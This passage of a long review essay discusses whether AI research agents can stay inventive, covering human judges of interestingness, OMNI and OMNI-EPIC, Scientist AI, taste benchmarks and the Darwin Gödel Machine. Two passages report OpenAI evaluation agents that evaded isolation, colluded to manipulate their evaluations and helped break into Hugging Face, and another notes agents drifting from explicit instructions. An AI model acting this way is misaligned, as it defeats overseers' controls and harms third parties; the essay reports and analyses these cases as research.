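The funding example assumed that the two approaches fail for different reasons. If copies of one model staff both teams, they may share a blind spot that makes both approaches fail, in which case the second team adds much less than 12 points. Törnberg therefore recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording their judgments before they see one another's. That may not be enough, because *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that models from different families converge on a narrow range of outputs. Its results support using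 specialized models to counter this convergence.

Evidence from human science is mixed. James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but their work collectively moved toward areas with the most data. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports a 4.63 percent reduction in topics studied and a 22 percent drop in engagement between scientists. However, Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025, so most of that period predates today's language models.

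Studies of the years since ChatGPT find less narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured variety by how little the terminology of randomly paired papers overlapped. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began long before 2022. An apparent decline in biomedicine came largely from standard passages on topics such as licensing and authors' roles.

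In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and found that the average number of fields in which each published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025. Papers in major fields also became less concentrated on a few topics. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the change, because the scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI had already been more exploratory before 2023.

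An AI tool that needs plentiful data may draw researchers to crowded subjects, while one that fills gaps in the data can draw them away. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, supplied information about proteins that few people had studied. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. All these studies concern people who use AI, though, and a population of only AI agents could behave differently.

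### Whose goals drive the group

Human communities consist of people with their own goals, so we can't tell from their history whether a group would keep inventing without them. Biological evolution can produce new things without goals, as it did when molds evolved penicillin. For culture, the closest test is TerraLingua, where output fell by more than half when agents weren't invited to choose goals. Even without that invitation, the agents had assigned personalities and ran on a model trained on human writing, so they were hardly free of human motives.

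The members don't have to seek novelty, however. A scientist may want a cure, a promotion or victory over a rival, and any of these can lead to new ideas when other people keep changing what it takes to succeed. A few members who do seek novelty might still be valuable. TerraLingua urged either every agent to innovate or none, so it didn't test a population in which, say, one agent in twenty explores while the rest find food.

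A population can also pursue goals that no person chose. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorized way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. According to Törnberg, they also developed shared objectives beyond their assigned tasks. They organized efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn about the evaluation system.

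These agents worked together toward aims that emerged from their exchanges, unlike herders who ruin a shared pasture without wanting to. OpenAI assigned the tasks and let the agents choose their methods, which resembles the division of labor that Törnberg recommends. Törnberg's proposal would add monitoring and rules for how agents interact, whereas the evaluations relied on the agents not interacting.

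## The case for keeping humans as judges of what is interesting

Törnberg would let AI agents choose their methods while people choose the standards. The same division can work within a single search, where machines produce candidates and people decide which ones to pursue, as Picbreeder's visitors did. The main argument for this is that nobody has written a formula for interestingness. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, point out that an agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial variations, and that one rewarded for learning progress can spend forever rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. People can often recognize an interesting result even when they can't say why it is interesting.

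Humans can judge what is interesting in several ways, some of which take much more of their time than others. Suppose a drug-discovery system produces 10,000 proposals a week and an expert needs ten minutes to assess each one. Assessing them all would take about 1,667 hours, or roughly 42 experts working full time. If a model that has learned human taste makes the choices, the experts need no time once the model is ready. If the model draws up a shortlist of 50 for an expert to choose from, the expert needs a little over eight hours. The expert makes the final choice but never sees the other 9,950 proposals, including any good ones that the model rejected.

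### A language model as judge

OMNI is a training method with a learned model of human taste. Zhang and colleagues, who include Stanley and Clune, reasoned that language models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from text in which people describe what excites or bores them. In the basic version, an agent has a fixed pool of tasks, and the program repeats four steps:

1. Test the agent on the tasks from time to time, and keep two running averages of its success rate on each one. One average changes quickly and the other slowly.
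2. Calculate learning progress from the gap between the two averages. The gap is close to zero for tasks that the agent has already mastered or can't do at all, so this step filters for learnability.
3. Tell a language model which tasks the agent does well, and ask which of the others people would find interesting to learn next.
4. Multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001, and then draw practice tasks at random, favoring those with high weights.

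Zhang and colleagues tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the 105 achievable tasks all showed equal learning progress, the interesting ones would get 14 percent of the practice without the judge and more than 99 percent with it.

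| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress, with the judge | 14 | 82 | 78% |

These are medians over ten runs, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time. With the judge, the agent hardly practiced the boring tasks but still learned more of them, presumably because collecting seven pieces of wood takes much the same skill as collecting one. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the agent learned one task with random choice, four with learning progress, and eight with learning progress and the judge together.

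The language model did almost as well as an idealized judge the researchers built for comparison. But the researchers had decided for themselves which tasks were boring, and a few lines of code could have flagged the repeats. The language model also coped with two other kinds of boring task: combinations of interesting tasks, and the same task under another name. The Crafter results are therefore good evidence that a language model can weed out near-duplicates and that this helps, but much weaker evidence that it can recognize a promising idea unlike anything it has read.

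In a third experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 also invented the tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had done them. The agent learned 13 tasks, but only two when the program used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks. Most of the random tasks were too hard, however, so GPT-4 may have helped as much by generating tasks of suitable difficulty as by generating interesting ones.

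### Environments written as code

The kitchen still limited what GPT-4 could propose. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the whole environment as computer code. Their program works in a loop:

1. Pick a random task from an archive and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including ones that the agents failed.
2. Have a language model read these and describe a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
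3. Have a language model turn the description into code for the surroundings, the reward, and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
4. Have a judge, also a language model, compare the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. If the judge finds it uninteresting, discard it.
5. Train an agent on the task, starting from the network that learned the closest solved task.
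6. Check the result with a separate piece of code. Solved tasks go into the archive. Failed ones go back for changes, such as fewer obstacles, and enter the archive as failures if the agent still can't do them.

The POET paper left varying the reward to future work, and OMNI-EPIC writes a new reward for every task. In principle, code can describe any environment a computer can simulate, but Faldor and colleagues tested OMNI-EPIC in one physics simulator, mainly with one robot that had six possible actions.

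In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, so the program combined the two, and an agent learned the combined task as well. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. Over the run, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1.

To find out which parts mattered, Faldor and colleagues compared the complete program with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one without the judge. They first ran each version three times without training any agents, assuming that every task could be solved, and sorted the tasks into a grid by their descriptions and code. The complete program filled significantly more of the grid than either reduced version. They then ran each version five times with training and counted the tasks that were learnable, eventually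 solved, and interesting. The complete program again had the highest count, which was still rising when the runs ended.

The grid result is more convincing than the second comparison, in which a foundation model decided which tasks counted as interesting. That favors a program that already uses such a model to choose its tasks. The training runs were also short, so a rising count is weak evidence of endless novelty. In a separate check, 50 people agreed with the program's verdicts on success 72.7 percent of the time, so some tasks marked as solved in the archive may not have been solved.

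OMNI-EPIC has a lot of freedom at level 2 and even writes the measure of success for each task. Its standard for what makes a task worth learning still comes from people, through their writing and the researchers' instructions. But that standard is no longer a formula anyone can read, so it is hard to know exactly what the judge applies.

### Co-improvement

OMNI uses a model of human taste in place of a person. Meta researchers Weston and Foerster want people themselves to stay involved. Their paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), proposes building AI specifically to do research with people, instead of AI that improves itself alone. People and AI would choose problems together, then jointly design benchmarks, methods and experiments and analyze the errors. Developers would measure and train these collaborative skills, as they have done with coding. The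 people should also become more capable in the process.

Weston and Foerster contrast co-improvement with the "era of experience" that Silver and Sutton foresee, in which agents design and run experiments on their own and people have fewer chances to intervene. They expect co-improvement to be faster as well as safer. People and AI currently have different strengths, and researchers took many wrong turns on the way to past AI breakthroughs. A good collaborator could shorten such detours.

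Weston and Foerster's paper has no experiment comparing a human-AI team with AI alone, so its claim about speed is a forecast. The claim also applies only for a limited time, because they expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. If people eventually slow the work down, the case for keeping them involved will have to rest on safety, or on the value of people deciding their own future.

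### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose "Scientist AI," a system with no goals. It would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. The other would use those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. The system would explain and predict but not act in the world.

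It could still propose hypotheses, because they are the theories it generates to explain the data. To propose an experiment, it could calculate how much each possible experiment would be expected to reduce its uncertainty:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

Suppose a drug against a parasite fails in patients, and two explanations are equally likely: the drug breaks down in the blood, or it can't get into the parasite. The uncertainty is 1 bit. A blood test would show a low level of the drug 90 percent of the time if the first explanation is right and 10 percent if the second is. Either result would make one explanation 90 percent likely and leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the test's expected information gain is 0.53 bits. Repeating the trial would provide no information, because the drug would fail again under either explanation.

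Schmidhuber's curious agents measure information gain in bits and act to increase it. A Scientist AI would instead estimate, when asked, how many bits an experiment such as a blood test would yield, and people would decide whether to run it. People would also have to choose the subject, since an experiment can yield plenty of information about something nobody cares about.

The separation depends on how people use the system. If a laboratory automatically ran whichever experiment had the highest expected gain, the laboratory and the system together would behave much like one of Schmidhuber's agents. If people considered each proposal properly, the work could go only as fast as they could read. The 2025 paper proposes a research plan, so it can't show how much discovery would be lost by using this kind of system.

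### How good machine taste is

All these arrangements depend on how far machines can be trusted to choose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

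The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human experts would match them 77 percent of the time. The weakest model scored about 41 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the researchers removed the question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs with different questions.

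Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on TASTE. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so luck can easily shift a score by ten points, which makes it a poor guide to which model has the best taste. Still, the two results suggest that better general ability doesn't automatically bring better agreement with these researchers.

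A second benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), produced very different results. It gave models eight problems in AI development, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning language models. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the results and designs the next one. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

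If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing time to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model's score, or multiplier, is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final results, ignoring computing time, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treats the benchmark as a sign of growing creativity. In *Import AI 476* (2026), he now thinks it more likely that AI will become able to fully improve itself in 2027.

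The two benchmarks use the word "taste" for different skills.

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| The model's job | Pick the better of two proposals | Design a series of experiments on a given problem |
| Feedback along the way | None | Results after each experiment |
| Test of success | Agreement with experienced researchers | Measured performance of the final product |
| Best model | 60%, against an estimated 77% for experts | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |

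TasteVal mostly measures level 1, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose both the problems and the scores. They also designed the problems to be easy to check and to give quick feedback. TASTE comes closer to level 2, but it can't show that the experts' favorites would have led to better research. The experts in TasteVal weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so neither benchmark tested the kind of team that Weston and Foerster propose.

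*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 in four fields and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' ideas covered a much narrower range than people's, even though each one could look novel and feasible on its own. A person choosing among models' ideas may therefore have less variety to choose from than they would expect from the number of ideas.

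### The human bottleneck

Good human judgment takes time. In TASTE, four researchers assessed the proposals for each question, spending 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes in discussion for every five questions. This came to about 90 hours of work for 135 proposals, or 40 minutes per proposal. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only the judgments they felt strongly confident about.

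De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), who study how companies develop products, write in *Innovating with Generative AI* that evaluators already tend to be biased against original ideas. A large number of proposals rushes them into mental shortcuts that penalize novelty even more. Evaluators can also give weak ideas high scores because the AI writing is fluent. *IdeaTaste* gives some reason to worry about this, since its blinded experts found the models' proposals closest to real papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

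De Freitas and colleagues suggest putting all ideas into a common format, hiding who wrote them, and having AI make the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it. They would also let language models help sort submissions so that people read only those needing careful review. This sorting brings back the shortlist and the risk that the model drops a good idea.

### When the judge is wrong

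Zhang and colleagues expect that any learned judge of interestingness will develop faults once another system trains against it. A generator rewarded for high scores might learn, for example, to give its tasks surprising titles because the judge rates any such task highly. They propose continually collecting human ratings of the judge's output and retraining it, much as developers use human feedback to train chatbots. This takes far less human time than having people rate every candidate.

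New ratings would also help with a second weakness, which is that a judge trained on old decisions can preserve old taste. De Freitas and colleagues warn that AI trained on a company's past choices will repeat, on a larger scale, the biases of the panel that made them. They recommend training it instead on how products performed after launch. That works only for launched products, and in basic science the equivalent results may take decades. Faldor and colleagues hope that a judge shown a growing archive of discoveries will develop taste beyond its training data, but they haven't tested this.

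Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones is a harder problem because it applies to people as much as to models. If nobody can tell which odd results will matter later, even excellent judges will reject some of the most important ones. In *IdeaTaste*, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, and the study interprets this as a sign that the ideas were weaker, not that researchers had overlooked them. That is probably true of most of them. But the experts were judging how likely the ideas were to succeed, and they would also have given a low rating to a stepping stone they misjudged.

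One reply is that judges might do better to look for what is interesting now than for what will succeed. Picbreeder's visitors did this when they kept whatever they liked. Zhang and colleagues believe that people can sense potential without knowing where it leads.

Another reply is to use many judges and keep any idea that at least one of them finds interesting. If each judge has an independent 10 percent chance of keeping an odd but valuable result, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 judges will keep it. Disagreement among experts, which is a nuisance in a benchmark, is useful here. Twenty copies of one model would lose most of that benefit because they have the same blind spots.

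A search can also keep what its judges reject. People could then read a random sample of the rejects to see where a learned judge departs from human taste, but they would miss the stepping stones that neither they nor the judge recognize. Those can be recovered later only if the search has stored them. OMNI-EPIC keeps the tasks its agents failed but discards the ones its judge rejected as boring, so a later judge with different taste could not reconsider them.

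## Whether endless novelty requires goals inside the system

"Open-ended" can describe what a system produces or what it aims for, and much of the disagreement about self-chosen goals comes from confusing the two. Picbreeder produced new pictures for years although its software had no goals of its own, because visitors selected the pictures they liked for it to build on. An autotelic agent keeps setting its own goals, but it can still run out of things to do in a small world.

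Whether a system keeps producing new things can be independent of whether its goals change. Suppose one laboratory's AI has one permanent goal, to keep malaria treatable. The parasite keeps evolving resistance, so the AI has to keep inventing drugs, and its products could be open-ended even though its goal is fixed. Another laboratory's AI picks a different disease every Monday but always tests the same ten compounds, so it soon produces nothing new.

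Sigaud and colleagues trace both meanings through the field's history. Artificial-life researchers, and later the designers of POET, looked for open-endedness in the environment, asking what makes a world keep generating new forms or problems. Around 2000, the roboticist Juyang Weng and his colleagues looked for it in the agent, which was meant to keep developing new abilities under an internal program. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness only in terms of the artifacts produced, so their definition is neutral between the two views. Amayuelas and colleagues follow the agent tradition by requiring an open-ended curious agent to come up with its own questions.

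### Three layers of incentives

A goal can also sit in several places. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three layers:

- The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, including unstated wishes such as that nobody comes to harm.
- The explicit incentives are the pressures that the designer actually builds into the search.
- The agent incentives are whatever the agents that emerge from the search end up pursuing.

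In ordinary machine learning, the ideal objective and the explicit incentive are nearly the same, since someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer guesses that an explicit incentive, such as a reward for novelty, will produce the desired result among many others. Ecoffet and colleagues compare choosing the incentive to writing the rules of an economy.

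Biological evolution had no designer, so it has no ideal objective. For the sake of argument, Ecoffet and colleagues assign it one, beneficial general intelligence, because some researchers hope to produce that by imitating evolution. Its explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce. The agent incentives include hunger and sexual desire, which helped our ancestors reproduce but can now work against survival. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. People can also question their desires and decide to pursue justice or mathematics instead, which is level 3 self-direction, even though the process that produced them had no self-direction.

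Evolution ran for roughly three billion years before any animal had a brain, and in that time it produced photosynthesis and complex cells. Unless a bacterium that swims toward sugar counts as having a goal, novelty can continue for a very long time without one. Goals may still have changed what came later. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes a view held by Howard Pattee and Hiroki Sayama, in which organisms create mechanisms, such as language, that make later evolution more open-ended. Evolution therefore shows that goals aren't strictly necessary, but engineers don't have the planet or the three billion years that it had.

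### Six systems compared

| System | Are the products open-ended? | Self-direction | Who holds the standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological evolution | Yes, so far | None in the process, up to level 3 in people | Nobody; whatever reproduces persists |
| Picbreeder | Yes, while people kept choosing | None in the software | Each visitor |
| POET | For a time, until its obstacle courses run out | Level 2, within obstacle courses | The designers, through fixed formulas |
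| AlphaEvolve | Only until the score stops improving | Level 1 | Whoever writes the scoring program |
| Autotelic agent | Until it masters its world | Level 2, plus some of level 3 if it learns its own tests of success | Mostly the designers, who write the drive that selects goals |
| Human research community | Yes, with no end in sight | All three levels | Its members, funders and journals, who can revise it |

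Evolution and human research have the best records of producing novelty, but they are at opposite extremes of self-direction. Both take place in a very rich world where each new thing changes what can come next. POET and the autotelic agent have more self-direction than evolution but operate in much smaller worlds.

Six cases are too few to separate the effect of goals from the effect of a rich world. The table also contains no artificial system with full self-direction at level 3, so it can't show what such a system would produce.

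### Fixed goals run out

An agent can exhaust any finite list of goals, so such a list can never be open-ended under the definition from Sigaud and colleagues. But a single goal can require any number of products. The malaria system never completes its goal, because the parasite keeps changing what is needed to meet it. Similarly, the goal "survive and reproduce" has kept requiring new adaptations for the whole history of life.

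This argument supports the need for a continuing supply of new problems, so something has to work at level 2. The problems could come from a rival, a parasite, a task generator or a person, and don't have to come from the agent. The argument doesn't support a need for level 3, since the standard can stay the same while the problems change. It also applies to agents that choose their own goals, since they can run out of new problems too.

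### Nobody can list the stepping stones

Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones is a good reason to give a search freedom over its route (level 1). It also supports level 2 when the stepping stone is a problem nobody would have assigned, as when POET's walker learned to cross flat ground well by practicing on stumps.

The argument from deceptive objectives is an awkward one for putting goals inside the system, because if it succeeds, it counts against ambitious goals whether the system or a person chose them. An objective is deceptive when it is far from what the searcher can do now, whoever chose it. An agent that sets itself the goal of curing Alzheimer's disease, and then ranks every experiment by how close it seems to a cure, will get stuck in the same places as an agent given that goal by a person.

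Endless novelty also doesn't require a system to choose its own standards. A search must not apply its final standard too early, but a fixed rule can prevent this by keeping anything unusual that meets some minimal requirement.

### Individuals that choose where to act

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, came closer to requiring agency. They proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary system must meet:

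1. Individuals must satisfy a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals create new opportunities to satisfy that criterion.
3. Individuals decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals have no limit in principle.

Soros and Stanley's case for condition 3 resembles the stepping-stone argument. If giraffes didn't head for the trees themselves, something else would have to send each animal to its best opportunity. They call this imaginary guide an oracle. It would have to anticipate opportunities that didn't exist when the search began. No designer could build it to do that, so its choices would be effectively arbitrary.

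Chromaria is a simulated world built to test such conditions. Each colored creature starts at the center, moves around, and gets one attempt to plant itself. If its colors are close enough to those it senses at that spot, it succeeds and can reproduce. Successful creatures stay where they planted themselves, so their colors give later creatures new places to try.

The 2014 experiment tested only condition 2. Soros and Stanley made the creatures unable to sense one another, which left only the original scenery to match. They ran this version and the normal one five times each from two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread and diversified in every normal run and in none of the altered ones. For one starting creature, a measure of how much the creatures' paths varied averaged 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the altered runs. For the other, the averages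 were 1,579 and 625.

This is good evidence that creatures need to create opportunities for one another, at least in Chromaria. The 2014 paper supports condition 3 with reasoning alone. Soros's 2018 dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, describes a wider set of Chromaria experiments designed to validate the conditions.

This reasoning has a gap, because a guide doesn't have to foresee opportunities if it can test them as they appear. POET does this by trying every walker on every active course and moving the best one onto each course. With 20 courses, that takes only a few hundred trials. Testing every combination would be impractical in a world as large as Earth, so condition 3 may be necessary more for efficiency than in principle.

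"Deciding" also means very little here. A Chromarian's neural network turns what it senses into movement, and the creature plants itself when one output passes a threshold. It cannot decide that matching colors is no longer worthwhile, because Soros and Stanley set that criterion. Condition 3 therefore requires level 1, with a small amount of level 2 in the choice among opportunities. Hughes and colleagues read it even more loosely, as analogous to their rule that the observer must not interfere with the system.

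Researchers should treat all such lists as provisional. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) collects several sets of proposed conditions and observes that researchers keep having to refine them as new evidence appears.

### Caring about the answer

The argument that reaches level 3 most directly is that nobody can ask good questions without caring about the answers. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call choosing a problem "categorically different" from solving one. They say this choice combines theoretical importance, practicality, the needs of the community and an innate human need to understand the universe, in ways that are hard to specify formally.

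Bisht and colleagues use the search for solid battery electrolytes as an example. A program such as MatterGen can generate materials optimized for any property that people specify, but someone still has to judge whether the main obstacle is conductivity, stability where the materials meet, or the difficulty of manufacturing. The researchers limit their claim to the natural sciences and don't dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, where checking is fast.

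Their argument shows that a fully autonomous scientist would need some standard for choosing problems. It doesn't show that discovery would stop if people kept supplying that standard, or that the standard has to involve caring. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a partial counterexample in a system that has no research goal and looks for results that surprise a language model. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67 percent of the findings that surprised the model also surprised experts in the field. A fixed measure of surprise was enough to produce those questions, although surprising answers aren't necessarily important.

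Current agents do worse on importance. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) studied Station, a simulated research community in which six language-model agents choose their own directions under a broad question that people supply. One question was whether a program that had learned a box-pushing game makes internal plans. A researcher from the original human study of this question rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond that study's findings and gave 75 percent of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they dwelt on minor details. This is one expert's opinion, and the expert may have favored the original study's approach.

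Caring also makes researchers persist. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a crystal with fivefold symmetry, which theory ruled out, and he faced years of hostility before others accepted his finding. An agent that didn't care about the answer might have dismissed the observation as an error.

But Station suggests that persistence can come from outside the agent. A supervising agent holds each researcher to its own proposal for a set period. Every 50 rounds, the program also makes the researchers stop and consider whether people in the field would find their work important. One agent had been studying how the game-playing program tracks fixed walls. After such a pause, it applied the same method to movable boxes, which were much more relevant to planning. When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, the share of the human paper's findings that the agents recovered fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent.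 They made only three runs, and because they removed the mechanisms together, the separate effects are unknown.

The argument from caring supports level 3 in the sense that someone must have a standard that no current formula captures, but it does not yet show that the system itself must have that standard.

### Goals that nobody put in

Even if novelty doesn't require goals, an inventive system designed without them might still produce agents that have them, as evolution did. When a search produces agents that can learn, Ecoffet and colleagues expect those agents to develop their own incentives, regardless of what the designer specified. Hughes and colleagues list a related problem, goal misgeneralization, among the risks of open-ended AI. For example, if the exit was always on the right during training, an agent might learn to go right instead of learning to find the exit, and nobody would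 notice the error until the exit moved.

It is less clear whether an agent can acquire new goals just by working on something for a long time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents gradually stopped following explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be.

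This "instruction drift" looks more like agents losing their instructions than forming new aims. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent, which an agent with its own project would presumably have spent. The OpenAI agents that helped break into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a better candidate for having formed new aims, because they worked together at length to get information about their evaluation. But learning how the scoring worked could have served their assigned goal of scoring well. A cleaner test would change an agent's instructions halfway through a long task and measure what it gives up to keep pursuing the old aim.

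### An experiment that could decide

Du and Chung's test of Station is the closest so far to a direct comparison. They took three questions from recent conference papers, withheld the findings, and turned off web access. They divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 parts and counted a part as recovered if a system reported something substantially similar with evidence. Station recovered 62.7 percent of the parts on average. Two centrally coordinated systems had the same total experiment time, but Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 15.4 percent and AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4 and 20.6 percent, depending on the model. A blinded expert check largely agreed with the automated grading.

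These numbers can't isolate the value of freedom, because Station also mixed models from three companies and gave its agents a shared literature, and people chose the main question for every system. The scoring also rewards agreement with what human researchers found, so a group that dropped the question for a better one would have scored zero.

Du and Chung also gave Station two topics without a reference paper. One was subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait, such as a preference for cats, to a student model through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. The agents found that the transfer failed with one large add-on to the student's network, and that training the add-on only in the early layers restored it. Du and Chung believe this finding is new. It shows that agents can choose their own approach within an assigned topic, but the experiment had no comparison group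 that was told what to try.

A decisive experiment would give every group the same model, tools, memory and computing budget, and change only who chooses.

| Group | Who picks the next problem | Who decides which results to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Experts | Experts, by a fixed rule |
| Prompted | The model, when a timer asks | Experts, by the same rule |
| Free | The model, whenever it likes | Experts, by the same rule |
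| Self-judging | The model, whenever it likes | The model, which can revise the rule |

Comparing the first three groups would test whether assigned tasks or a timer work as well as free time, which the island study did not test. If the self-judging group did better, that would be the first real evidence for level 3. Since no experiment can run forever, the comparison would look at whether one group runs out of good results while another keeps producing them.

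The judges should be experts who don't know which group produced which result. The "shadow evaluations" by Kirgis and colleagues are a useful model. In these, researchers graded AI agents' attempts at the questions from their own unpublished papers. They had spent months on the subject, and they gave the two attempts overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But they knew that the work came from AI, and they may have preferred their own methods.

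Blinding would help with that, though it wouldn't make judgments reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun, so the experiment would need many results and several judges for each.

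Even then, the experiment would compare models with different amounts of freedom that had all learned from human writing, so no group would be free of human goals. The self-judging group would also be at a disadvantage because the experts would grade it by their own standards. If it came to value something that experts don't yet appreciate, it would lose points even if it was right, as Shechtman probably would have in 1982. Scoring the results again several years later, based on what other researchers had built on each one, would correct some of this.

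## Whether self-improving systems need to set their own tests

A few existing systems that rewrite their own code come close to the self-judging group in that experiment. In one of them, the test that scores the rewrites also changes.

Self-improving systems descend from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical AI systems. For example, a search tool might seem useful for a coding agent, but the agent's language model might misuse it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its program makes a change, measures the result, and stores every version that still works.

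### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine consists of a language model, which never changes, and the code around it, such as prompts, tools and a routine for working through a task. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
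2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test attempts, propose a new feature, and write that feature into a copy of its code.
3. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on the Polyglot exercises, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned, for instance, to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best one. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

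Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot scores below come from the 50 tasks that guided the search, on which the first agent scored 14 percent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always rewrites the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so it always rewrites the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

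The archive results support Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. But always rewriting the best agent nearly doubled the SWE-bench score, so a good deal of progress was possible without building on lower-scoring agents.

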